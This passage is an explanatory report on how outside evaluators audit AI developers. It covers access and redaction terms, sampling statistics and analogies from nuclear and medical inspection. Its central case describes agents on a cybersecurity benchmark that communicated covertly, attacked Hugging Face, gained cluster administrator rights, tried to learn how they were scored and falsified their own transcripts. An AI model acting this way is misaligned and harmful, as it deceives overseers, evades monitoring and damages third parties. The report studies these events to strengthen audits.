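METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which unpublished facts METR could use. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but could not veto it. Until a company approved its facts, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth developer took part and withdrew.

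The companies could redact or anonymise anything unpublished about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redacted material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that this judgement was subjective.

### The dispute over publication in October 2026

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. One of those people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

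Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

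These replies are compatible with much of what Reuters' sources described. Reuters saw one contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. A developer with such a contract can truthfully say that it doesn't approve reports, but if the contract defines confidential information broadly enough, the developer can still remove any finding based on its records.

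The companies have reason to worry about leaks. Evaluators may work for several competitors, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Reuters reports that the talks covered having a developer's staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. Being watched could make employees less candid in interviews, and the bar on simultaneous work would make it harder for the same person to compare two companies' practices.

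On 15 October Anthropic announced terms much closer to what Amodei had promised. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what Anthropic removed.

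Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier. New evaluators can therefore earn better terms, but Anthropic decides when they qualify.

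METR can't see customer data, so it can't use this access to check claims about private conversations with customers. It also can't see legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Not seeing the architecture could matter because some designs may let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit such a company, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners. This is a fair objection to any general conclusion about Anthropic, but six people with good access could still test a few specific claims thoroughly.

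### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, and thezvi quotes the terms of those agreements at length.

| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, who mostly talk to staff approved in advance |
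| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | A narrower subject than METR had proposed, with a second assessment of monitoring not yet settled |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

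Apollo published the most detailed rules. It will write two reports that include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

A separate rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in August, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from a gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but apparently can't report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and may protect the engineer too. But it can keep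 a true statement out of the report when only OpenAI holds the records that would confirm it, so readers should pay close attention to any refusals.

Critics point out that Apollo doesn't have an employee's access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale says that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessment teams. thezvi thinks the largest omission is that nobody is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

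OpenAI answers that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request a company statement on what they learn informally. OpenAI says it designed the process to balance deep access with security and confidentiality. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI lists source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources assessors may receive.

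The agreements fall short of Altman's promise, and OpenAI's reasons better explain why it started cautiously than why it promised more. But narrow access can produce strong evidence. METR may set its own priorities within the training run it examines and sample the model at different stages, which could tell it more about that run than a general look at the company would. Its findings won't support claims about other runs.

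### Independence from the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Even if every evaluator is honest, a company can choose one whose methods rarely find the problem it worries about. A body partly independent of management could make the choice, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can for some reviews. Without such a body, auditors should at least disclose who proposed them and whether the developer turned down anyone else.

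Payment is a familiar problem in financial audit, where companies pay their own auditors. METR doesn't take payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access and free use of their models. It also raised about $71 million in commitments from funders in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from developers. Smaller evaluators may not have that choice. Stan Ventures, a marketing site, reports that OpenAI compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the results. That rule helps prevent developers from paying for praise, but the hope of another contract may still influence an assessor.

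According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic requires its evaluators to be independent, for example by not holding shares in the developer or receiving funding from it. Other business ties can matter as much. Faculty, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, so it matters what else Accenture sells to Anthropic or buys from it. Goodfire's position is also awkward, because it is difficult to criticise a client that might buy your company. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

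Fear of losing access can influence even an evaluator that takes no money. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. For this reason, it offered the silent exit, objected to relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. METR and Redwood said their report on the Hugging Face attack was influenced by a similar concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. METR deserves credit for disclosing this pressure, and readers should assume that evaluators who don't mention it also feel it.

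Employees who talk to evaluators may face pressure too. OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI firings* (Geo News, 2026), the company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, and only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety groups. All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders.

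The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni and Korbak say the company cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal. OpenAI said Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove this access and opened a sensitive message by mistake.

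In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a breach beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The company did not give more specific reasons, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whose account is right.

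Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, employees who don't know which conversations led to the dismissals may say as little as possible to evaluators. Written rules on which channels staff may use and what they may discuss would protect both the company's secrets and the people an auditor needs to interview.

### A checklist of contract terms

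An auditor should negotiate the following terms before seeing any material, because it is harder to object once the work depends on the developer's cooperation.

| Term | What to ask for | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of the claims, systems and dates under review, and the right to follow evidence beyond them | The developer declaring a troubling run out of scope after the auditor finds it |
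| Choice of sample | The auditor draws the sample from a complete list, or specifies the search that produces it | The developer supplying only harmless or well-explained cases |
| Staff interviews | Private conversations with anyone who has relevant knowledge, and a written promise that staff may take part without penalty | Hearing only from people the developer has approved or who are afraid to disagree |
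| Publication | A fixed date, with the developer able to correct facts but not approve conclusions | A veto, or a delay until after the model's release |
| Notice of redactions | A mark at each cut, its category, and the right to say whether it affects the conclusions | Readers mistaking an edited report for a complete one |
| Refusals | The right to publish a list of requests that the developer refused or left unanswered | Missing evidence looking like a clean result |
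| Early exit | The right to say that the work ended early, and who ended it | A developer leaving quietly after a bad finding |

Most of these terms have precedents. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report marked each redaction where it occurred, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused an attestation. An auditor could start from AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations that METR staff contributed to (METR, 2025).

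A reader can use the same list to judge someone else's audit. Anthropic's published terms with METR are strong on publication and redactions, but they exclude customer data, which limits the choice of sample. OpenAI's terms with Apollo are fairly strong on redactions and refusals but weak on staff interviews.

Developers will resist some of these terms for good reasons, such as customer contracts that an auditor cannot change. An auditor who can secure only one term should ask for the right to report refusals. That right is harder to oppose, because a sentence such as "OpenAI did not provide the monitor's coverage records for August" reveals no trade secret.

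## Testing a sample that the developer has assembled

When a developer shares transcripts with an auditor, it usually makes the first selection itself, because it holds the logs. The auditor then has to determine what the developer omitted. The best public example is the METR and Redwood inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI supplied two differently chosen sets of transcripts and the researchers tested how complete each one was.

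### The incident and the inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before anyone there knew whose agents were responsible. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

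Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of records.

### From 285 transcripts to 1,196

OpenAI first gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. It later explained that it had found these 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. This is a sensible way to reconstruct a break-in, but the resulting sample can't show what share of the agents joined the attack, because it mostly leaves out those that didn't.

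On 3 August the researchers proposed a much broader collection. OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time, and the researchers agreed to continue with what they had as long as they could describe the gap. To measure it, they picked 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written those 15. They found only 3. OpenAI searched more carefully and found 6.

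Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack. It traced 25% of them to the 285 transcripts it had chosen to document the attack. Allowing for some it had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts under a simpler rule, which was to include every ExploitGym run by the two models from 7 to 13 July whose transcript mentioned the message board. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, this made about 1,300. The new rule was better because it didn't depend on what the agents did after they found the board, so it also included agents that stayed out of the attack.

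| Visit | Transcripts | What the researchers could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then 285 | Nothing with confidence, because they didn't know how OpenAI had built the sets |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | How agents reasoned about ethical limits, and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | How the agents' large joint projects developed, and that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts |

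The larger set also corrected a basic misreading. The researchers had thought that "PHASEONE", a term that recurred in the messages, meant a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the others' work. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Cotra says the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there. If the inquiry had ended after two days, as planned, its report would have missed this.

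The public account of the attack also changed. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that people had believed the agents were trying to get the answers to their test, but they already had a way to produce them. Most of the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

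### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

To test whether the transcripts are complete, the auditor checks that every message on the board matches an action in one of them. The auditor starts from the board because it might reveal actions missing from the transcripts, just as tracing delivery notes to a company's accounts might reveal missing entries.

For the final set, Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 random messages, excluding files, from 7 to 13 July. They had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that posted each one. It found 93. For six others it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because the transcript had a gap or stopped too early. It couldn't find an author for the last message. (The detailed breakdown in the report adds up to 101 messages, so one of its figures is wrong by one, which makes no difference to the conclusions.)

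The researchers concluded from the test that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of that activity. An auditor should keep these figures separate, because an agent may be in the set while the transcripts are missing the hour in which it did something important.

Samples of 100 leave some doubt about both figures. If 99 of 100 random messages have an author in the set, the true share could be as low as about 94.5% at 95% confidence, so "well over 95%" is a fair best estimate but slightly stronger than the sample supports. For actions, where 93 of 100 matched, the range is about 86% to 97%. Tracing 300 messages at the same success rate would have raised the lower limit for authors to about 97%.

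The researchers also made another estimate of the losses, based on the times when an agent's working environment reset itself and erased recent activity. This calculation gave 7.5%, which they lowered to 3–4% for reasons that OpenAI redacted. Both figures fit the main result, but a reader can't check the adjustment.

### What the message board could not show

A comparison like this can reveal a missing event only if the second record contains it, and the second record here was one message board. If OpenAI's search had missed 150 agents that joined the attack but never posted anything, the test would have given the same result. The sample also favoured agents that posted often, since an agent that posted only once had roughly a 1 in 600 chance of having its message drawn.

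Agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software. The researchers found this estimate plausible but didn't check it carefully. Their scans suggested that channels outside that software carried only a small share of the relevant messages. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because those weeks may extend beyond the seven days the researchers studied.

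A sample also cannot include messages that someone has deleted. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the board, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but saw none succeed, and they had no transcripts from after 13 July. They thought significant deletion was unlikely but could not rule it out.

Both records also came from OpenAI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed an agent from both records, but this test could not have detected such a removal. Hugging Face's own logs would be a better second record for the attack itself. An auditor could draw 100 of the more than 17,000 events that Hugging Face recorded and look for the agent action behind each one.

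The copy of the board had about 20 million entries, and the researchers worked with the 1.2 million that began with the agents' usual prefix. With an OpenAI researcher's help, they also examined the rest and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication. Any auditor who filters a large record should sample the rejected part in the same way.

### Questions, dates and redactions

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

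The agreement excluded the questions of whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. The Decoder reports that METR had argued in July that such inquiries should cover what motives drove the misbehaviour and how training produced them. The agreed questions covered the motives but not how training produced them.

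The period in scope ended on 13 July. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by Platformer, agents gained "full administrator access" to one of the company's research clusters over the next six days. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The Indian Express that this probably matters more than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. OpenAI's own report covers the whole two months, but in less depth.

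The researchers couldn't use the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. This prevented the most useful experiment, which would have been to rerun the agents with one condition changed. For example, it could have tested whether the agents would still have attacked Hugging Face if they had known that nothing would read their transcripts. Without such an experiment, the explanation of their motives rests on the reasoning they wrote down.

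OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public except the general scope and terms. The private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state at the top that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement is stronger evidence than a company's assurance about its own redactions, because it comes from researchers who had seen the missing text.

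### Transcripts that the agents had altered

Original logs can contain false outputs, though auditors usually treat them as better evidence than summaries. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained them. In these transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command, but a different command ran in its place and the transcript showed that command's output. All the cases that the researchers found were small, obvious tests of the technique. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good enough forgery would be undetectable.

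The figure of 96 is a minimum, because the researchers knew of cases that their search had missed. OpenAI had attested that the transcripts were unredacted, which may be true, but the attestation does not cover whether the agents had falsified the record before OpenAI stored it. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, would not solve this problem on their own, because the output was false when the system first recorded it.

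An auditor should compare the transcript with a log from a machine that the agent couldn't control. If the transcript shows a harmless command at 14:05 and a network log shows a large upload at the same time, at least one of the records is incomplete or false. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

To compare logs like this, an auditor needs accurate times, but the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. The researchers estimated the rest from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds across about 139,000 cases, but these cases came mainly from stretches with many known times. One of the worst errors was about nine hours. The researchers also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions,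 and their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

### Letting a model read the transcripts

People couldn't have read all the evidence in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If the average were 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for each transcript and about 100 working years for all 1,300.

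The researchers therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for free. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". One analysis agent omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

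Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the case didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

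These errors could have made the agents look more innocent, or better organised, than they were. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying but doubt they would have noticed if it had lied. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt expects that future models may well try to sabotage such investigations. Even so, the researchers learned far more with Sol than they could have by reading a few dozen transcripts themselves.

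An auditor who uses a model as a reader can reduce the risk in several ways:

- Use a model from another developer as well, and have people read the cases on which the two disagree.
- Require an exact quotation and its position in the transcript for every claim, and have an ordinary program check that the words are there.
- Add transcripts with known misbehaviour to the set, without telling the model, and count how many it finds.
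- Have people read some random passages that the model did not flag.

The third step lets the auditor estimate how many cases a search could have missed. For example, the researchers had Sol search for agents that tried to warn a human about the attack. It found between three and six that considered doing so, and none that tried. Suppose Sol would recognise such an attempt half the time and its misses were independent. If four agents had tried, Sol would have missed all four about 6% of the time, and if five had tried, it would have missed all five about 3% of the time. The search could therefore rule out five or more attempts with 95% confidence, but not four.

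### Was the inquiry independent?

Critics say it wasn't, because OpenAI set the terms. Common Dreams quotes two experts who wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, told The Indian Express that outsiders already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

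Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they admit that their worry about deterring other companies from inviting outsiders affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They add that OpenAI was forthcoming with answers and supplied more data when asked. OpenAI calls the collaboration an important precedent.

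The critics are right that an inquiry can't establish how serious the whole incident was if its subject chooses the dates and approves the questions. Their argument is weaker against the findings, several of which were worse for OpenAI than what the public already knew. The researchers also reported that OpenAI's first set of transcripts had left out most of the attack, and OpenAI confirmed this with a larger test.

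A reader should therefore trust the report's counts more than its tone. It also helps to read what the researchers wrote elsewhere. According to Platformer, Cotra wrote on her Substack that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is one researcher's opinion, but it is much more alarming than anything in the report's conclusions.

### How many transcripts to read

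An auditor who can sample from a complete set of transcripts may want to know how common a failure is, or whether any files were altered. The two questions need different calculations.

For the first, suppose a share p of a very large number of transcripts are failures. The chance that n random ones include no failures is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

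(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) = about 0.1%

If 3,000 random transcripts contain no failures, the auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The 3/n shortcut, used earlier for OpenAI's simulated tasks, comes from the same equation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. One failure would raise this limit to about 0.16%. If the readers recognised only 60% of the failures they saw and reported none, the limit would be 0.1% ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17%.

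For the second question, suppose someone has altered d of N files, and the auditor examines n at random. Each altered file has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. If the auditor will accept a chance β of missing them all, the number to examine is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

If 12 of 1,200 files have been altered, an auditor needs a random sample of about 265 files, or 1,200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/12)), to keep the chance of missing all 12 to 5%. Rarer alterations require much larger samples.

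| Altered files among 1,200 | Files to examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 60 | About 60 |
| 12 | About 265 |
| 3 | About 760 |
| 1 | 1,140 |

These figures assume that auditors recognise every altered file they examine. If they recognised only half, they would need to examine about 530 files to have the same chance of finding one of the 12.

This assumption mattered in the inquiry. Because 96 of the 1,300 transcripts had been altered, a random sample of 40 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. But an early search for deception missed the false outputs, so a sample of that size would have helped only if its readers knew what to look for.

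An auditor can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate how many misbehaving agents a clean sample could have missed. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and the inquiry covered only those connected with the attack or the board. Suppose there were 30,000 others, and an auditor read 3,000 of them at random and found no misbehaviour. If 29 or more of the 30,000 had misbehaved, the sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including one. The auditor could therefore say that fewer than 29 probably did. That limit is useful, though 28 agents could still do a lot of damage.

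### Why the auditor must draw the sample

These calculations assume that every file had the same chance of selection. A developer that chooses the files breaks this assumption, and a larger sample doesn't solve the problem. The developer could hand over 1,188 of the 1,200 files and still leave out all 12 altered ones.

This can also happen by accident if the developer's query excludes the kind of runs that were altered. OpenAI's first 285 transcripts were as many as a random sample might need, but they could not be used to estimate how often anything happened.

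In a sound procedure, the developer first lists every run in the population, and the auditor tests the list for completeness. The auditor should generate the random numbers that pick the sample only after the list is final, so that nobody can adjust the list to suit the numbers. The auditor can draw extra runs from groups where trouble is more likely, such as very long runs, but should calculate the rate of trouble in each group before combining the rates.

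Developers can still suggest transcripts to read. OpenAI's keyword search was a good way to find the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a random sample might have contained few of the important transcripts. The auditor should read both the suggested transcripts and a random sample, but calculate rates only from the random sample.

If 10 of the 265 files the auditor asks for are missing or unreadable, the auditor shouldn't replace them with 10 others, because altered files may be more likely than ordinary ones to be unavailable. The auditor should keep the 10 in the results as unexamined and ask why each one is unavailable.

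## Inspection methods from other confidential fields

Even an auditor who chooses the sample has to choose it from the developer's list of runs. Inspectors of other confidential material have the same problem. Some have a second record that the inspected party didn't write, but where inspectors lacked one, large omissions went unnoticed for years.

### Counting nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. The inspectors see plant designs and industrial processes that they must keep confidential. The public gets little more than the agency's yearly conclusions.

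Inspectors check a plant's material much as an auditor checks a shop's stock. A plant that starts the year with 1,000 kg, receives 500 kg and ships 450 kg should end with 1,050 kg. If inspectors measure 1,046 kg, then 4 kg is unaccounted for, either because someone took it or because the measurements were slightly wrong.

In a large plant, measurement error can hide a serious theft. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its accounts have a standard error of 1%, the error is 80 kg. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss only if it were at least about 260 kg (3.3 × 80 kg). The IAEA treats 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for a bomb.

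The inspectors therefore don't rely on arithmetic alone. They seal containers, so that a broken seal shows that someone may have opened one, and they install cameras in storage areas. They also make some visits at random or at short notice, which leaves an operator little time to bring back missing material. If there are too many items to measure, they measure a random sample, and they calculate its size with the same formula that gives the number of files to examine for alterations.

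### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

All these methods test what a country has declared. Iraq had declared its research reactors, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium in undeclared places, some of them on the same site as the reactors.

Iraq's military nuclear programme came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, when the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons-usable material and related facilities. According to an IAEA record from that year, the programme clearly breached Iraq's agreements, and Iraq had tried to conceal it. Even with inspectors in the country, Iraq's first two declarations were deficient.

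Iraq's plans for the declared fuel show how much difference a record made. Iraq had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the fuel and turn it into metal by April 1991, but air raids stopped the work in January. The IAEA concluded that extracting the uranium would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Detection might have come too late to prevent a bomb, but the inspectors knew how much fuel should be there, whereas they had no such figure for the secret plants.

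Governments supplied the evidence that the inspectors lacked. According to the IAEA's *Bulletin*, the press had speculated for years but there was no hard information, and national sources held what little else existed. The inspection team received edited versions of this material, and one of its first tasks was to trace a suspected programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges.

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies confirmed that inspectors had the right and duty to check that a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which a country can accept on top of its existing agreement. A country that accepts it must report more of its nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site.

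Inspectors also began to look for physical traces. According to the IAEA, a team on a mission to Iraq in November 1993 visited 41 sites and took samples, including water, sediment and living things, at 15 places along the Tigris and Euphrates. North Korea had said that it separated plutonium once, but chemical analysis of samples from the country had already indicated that it did so in more than one year.

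A false declaration is still useful to an inspector because it is a definite statement that later evidence can contradict. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American national laboratory PNNL, a speaker explains that verification starts with a declaration, although Iraq's was "not the most reliable". An AI auditor should similarly get the developer to declare all the systems in which its agents run.

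### Asking a warhead a yes-or-no question

If countries with nuclear weapons agree to dismantle warheads, inspectors need to confirm that an object in a container is a real warhead, but a detailed radiation measurement could reveal the warhead's design.

An information barrier is a device that takes a measurement, compares it with limits both sides have agreed on, and shows only a yes or a no. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices to check, among other things, whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than a certain amount.

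The two sides must fix the limits beforehand, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a precise number. Suppose the mass could be anything from 0 to 8 kg and the inspector could change the limit each time. The inspector could first ask whether the mass exceeded 4 kg, and each further answer would halve the remaining range. After ten questions, the inspector would know the mass to within about 8 grams.

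Each side also has to trust the device. The owner fears that it will store or transmit the measurement, while the inspector fears that the owner has rigged it to show "yes" every time. To address both fears, the two sides can build several identical devices together. The inspector chooses one at random to make the measurement and another to take apart. The device that has measured a warhead never leaves the owner's site.

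The three parties finished their technical work in 2002, but neither country submitted warhead material for inspection under the system. Even a perfect barrier can provide information only about the object being inspected. An AI developer could likewise use a device to report whether a set of transcripts contained more than an agreed number of serious cases, without showing anyone a transcript. The result would mean little if the developer had left out some of the transcripts.

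### Linking births to deaths

Britain reviews the deaths of women during pregnancy and in the year after it, using medical records that the public never sees. MBRRACE-UK, a research collaboration based at the University of Oxford, runs these confidential enquiries. Hospitals should report a death within a week, according to MBRRACE-UK's *Maternal data collection*, but coroners, pathologists and members of the public can also report one.

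For each maternal death it reviews, MBRRACE-UK collects the woman's records from every service that treated her, along with any post-mortem report and local investigation. Staff remove identifying details before the reviewers see the file. Experts from several professions then compare the care with national guidelines (Felker, Patel and colleagues, 2025, *Saving Lives, Improving Mothers' Care*). Privacy restrictions prevent identifiable records from leaving Northern Ireland, so a local office anonymises them first. An AI developer with customers in countries that restrict data transfers could use the same arrangement.

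MBRRACE-UK can find deaths that hospitals fail to report because the state registers births and deaths for its own purposes, and almost nobody is missing from the registers. Researchers link mothers' details in birth registrations to the deaths of women of reproductive age over the next 12 months, as *Examining the impact of introducing ICD-MM on observed trends in maternal mortality* (Knight, Nair and colleagues, 2016) describes. When they find an unreported death, they ask the hospitals where the birth and the death occurred for the medical records.

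The first trial of linkage, on deaths from 1997 to 1999, found 200 deaths in addition to the 378 reported to the enquiries (Oates, 2003, *Suicide*).

| Deaths from 1997 to 1999 | Reported | Found by linkage | Share missing from the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 378 | 200 | 35% |
| Suicides | 28 | 48 | 63% |
| All other causes | 350 | 152 | 30% |

Adding the missing deaths changed the main finding. Suicide was the second most common cause among the reported deaths, behind blood clots, but the most common among all the deaths. Most of the missing deaths came more than six weeks after the birth, and a maternity unit may never learn that a former patient killed herself months later, so concealment is probably not the explanation. An AI developer's list of incidents could similarly miss harms that appear long after a conversation ends.

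The researchers knew from the linkage that the 200 women had died but had too little detail to include them in the report, so they could not say how many of those who killed themselves had been seriously ill. Britain has no national record of miscarriages, so Knight and colleagues think the enquiries may still miss some deaths after an early pregnancy loss.

Sweden's experience suggests that this kind of omission also happens outside Britain. *Maternal mortality in Sweden 1988–2007* found 64% more maternal deaths than the official underlying causes of death had shown. Reading the contributory causes and linking the death register to the birth register identified nearly all the additional deaths. In 23 cases, the death certificate did not mention pregnancy.

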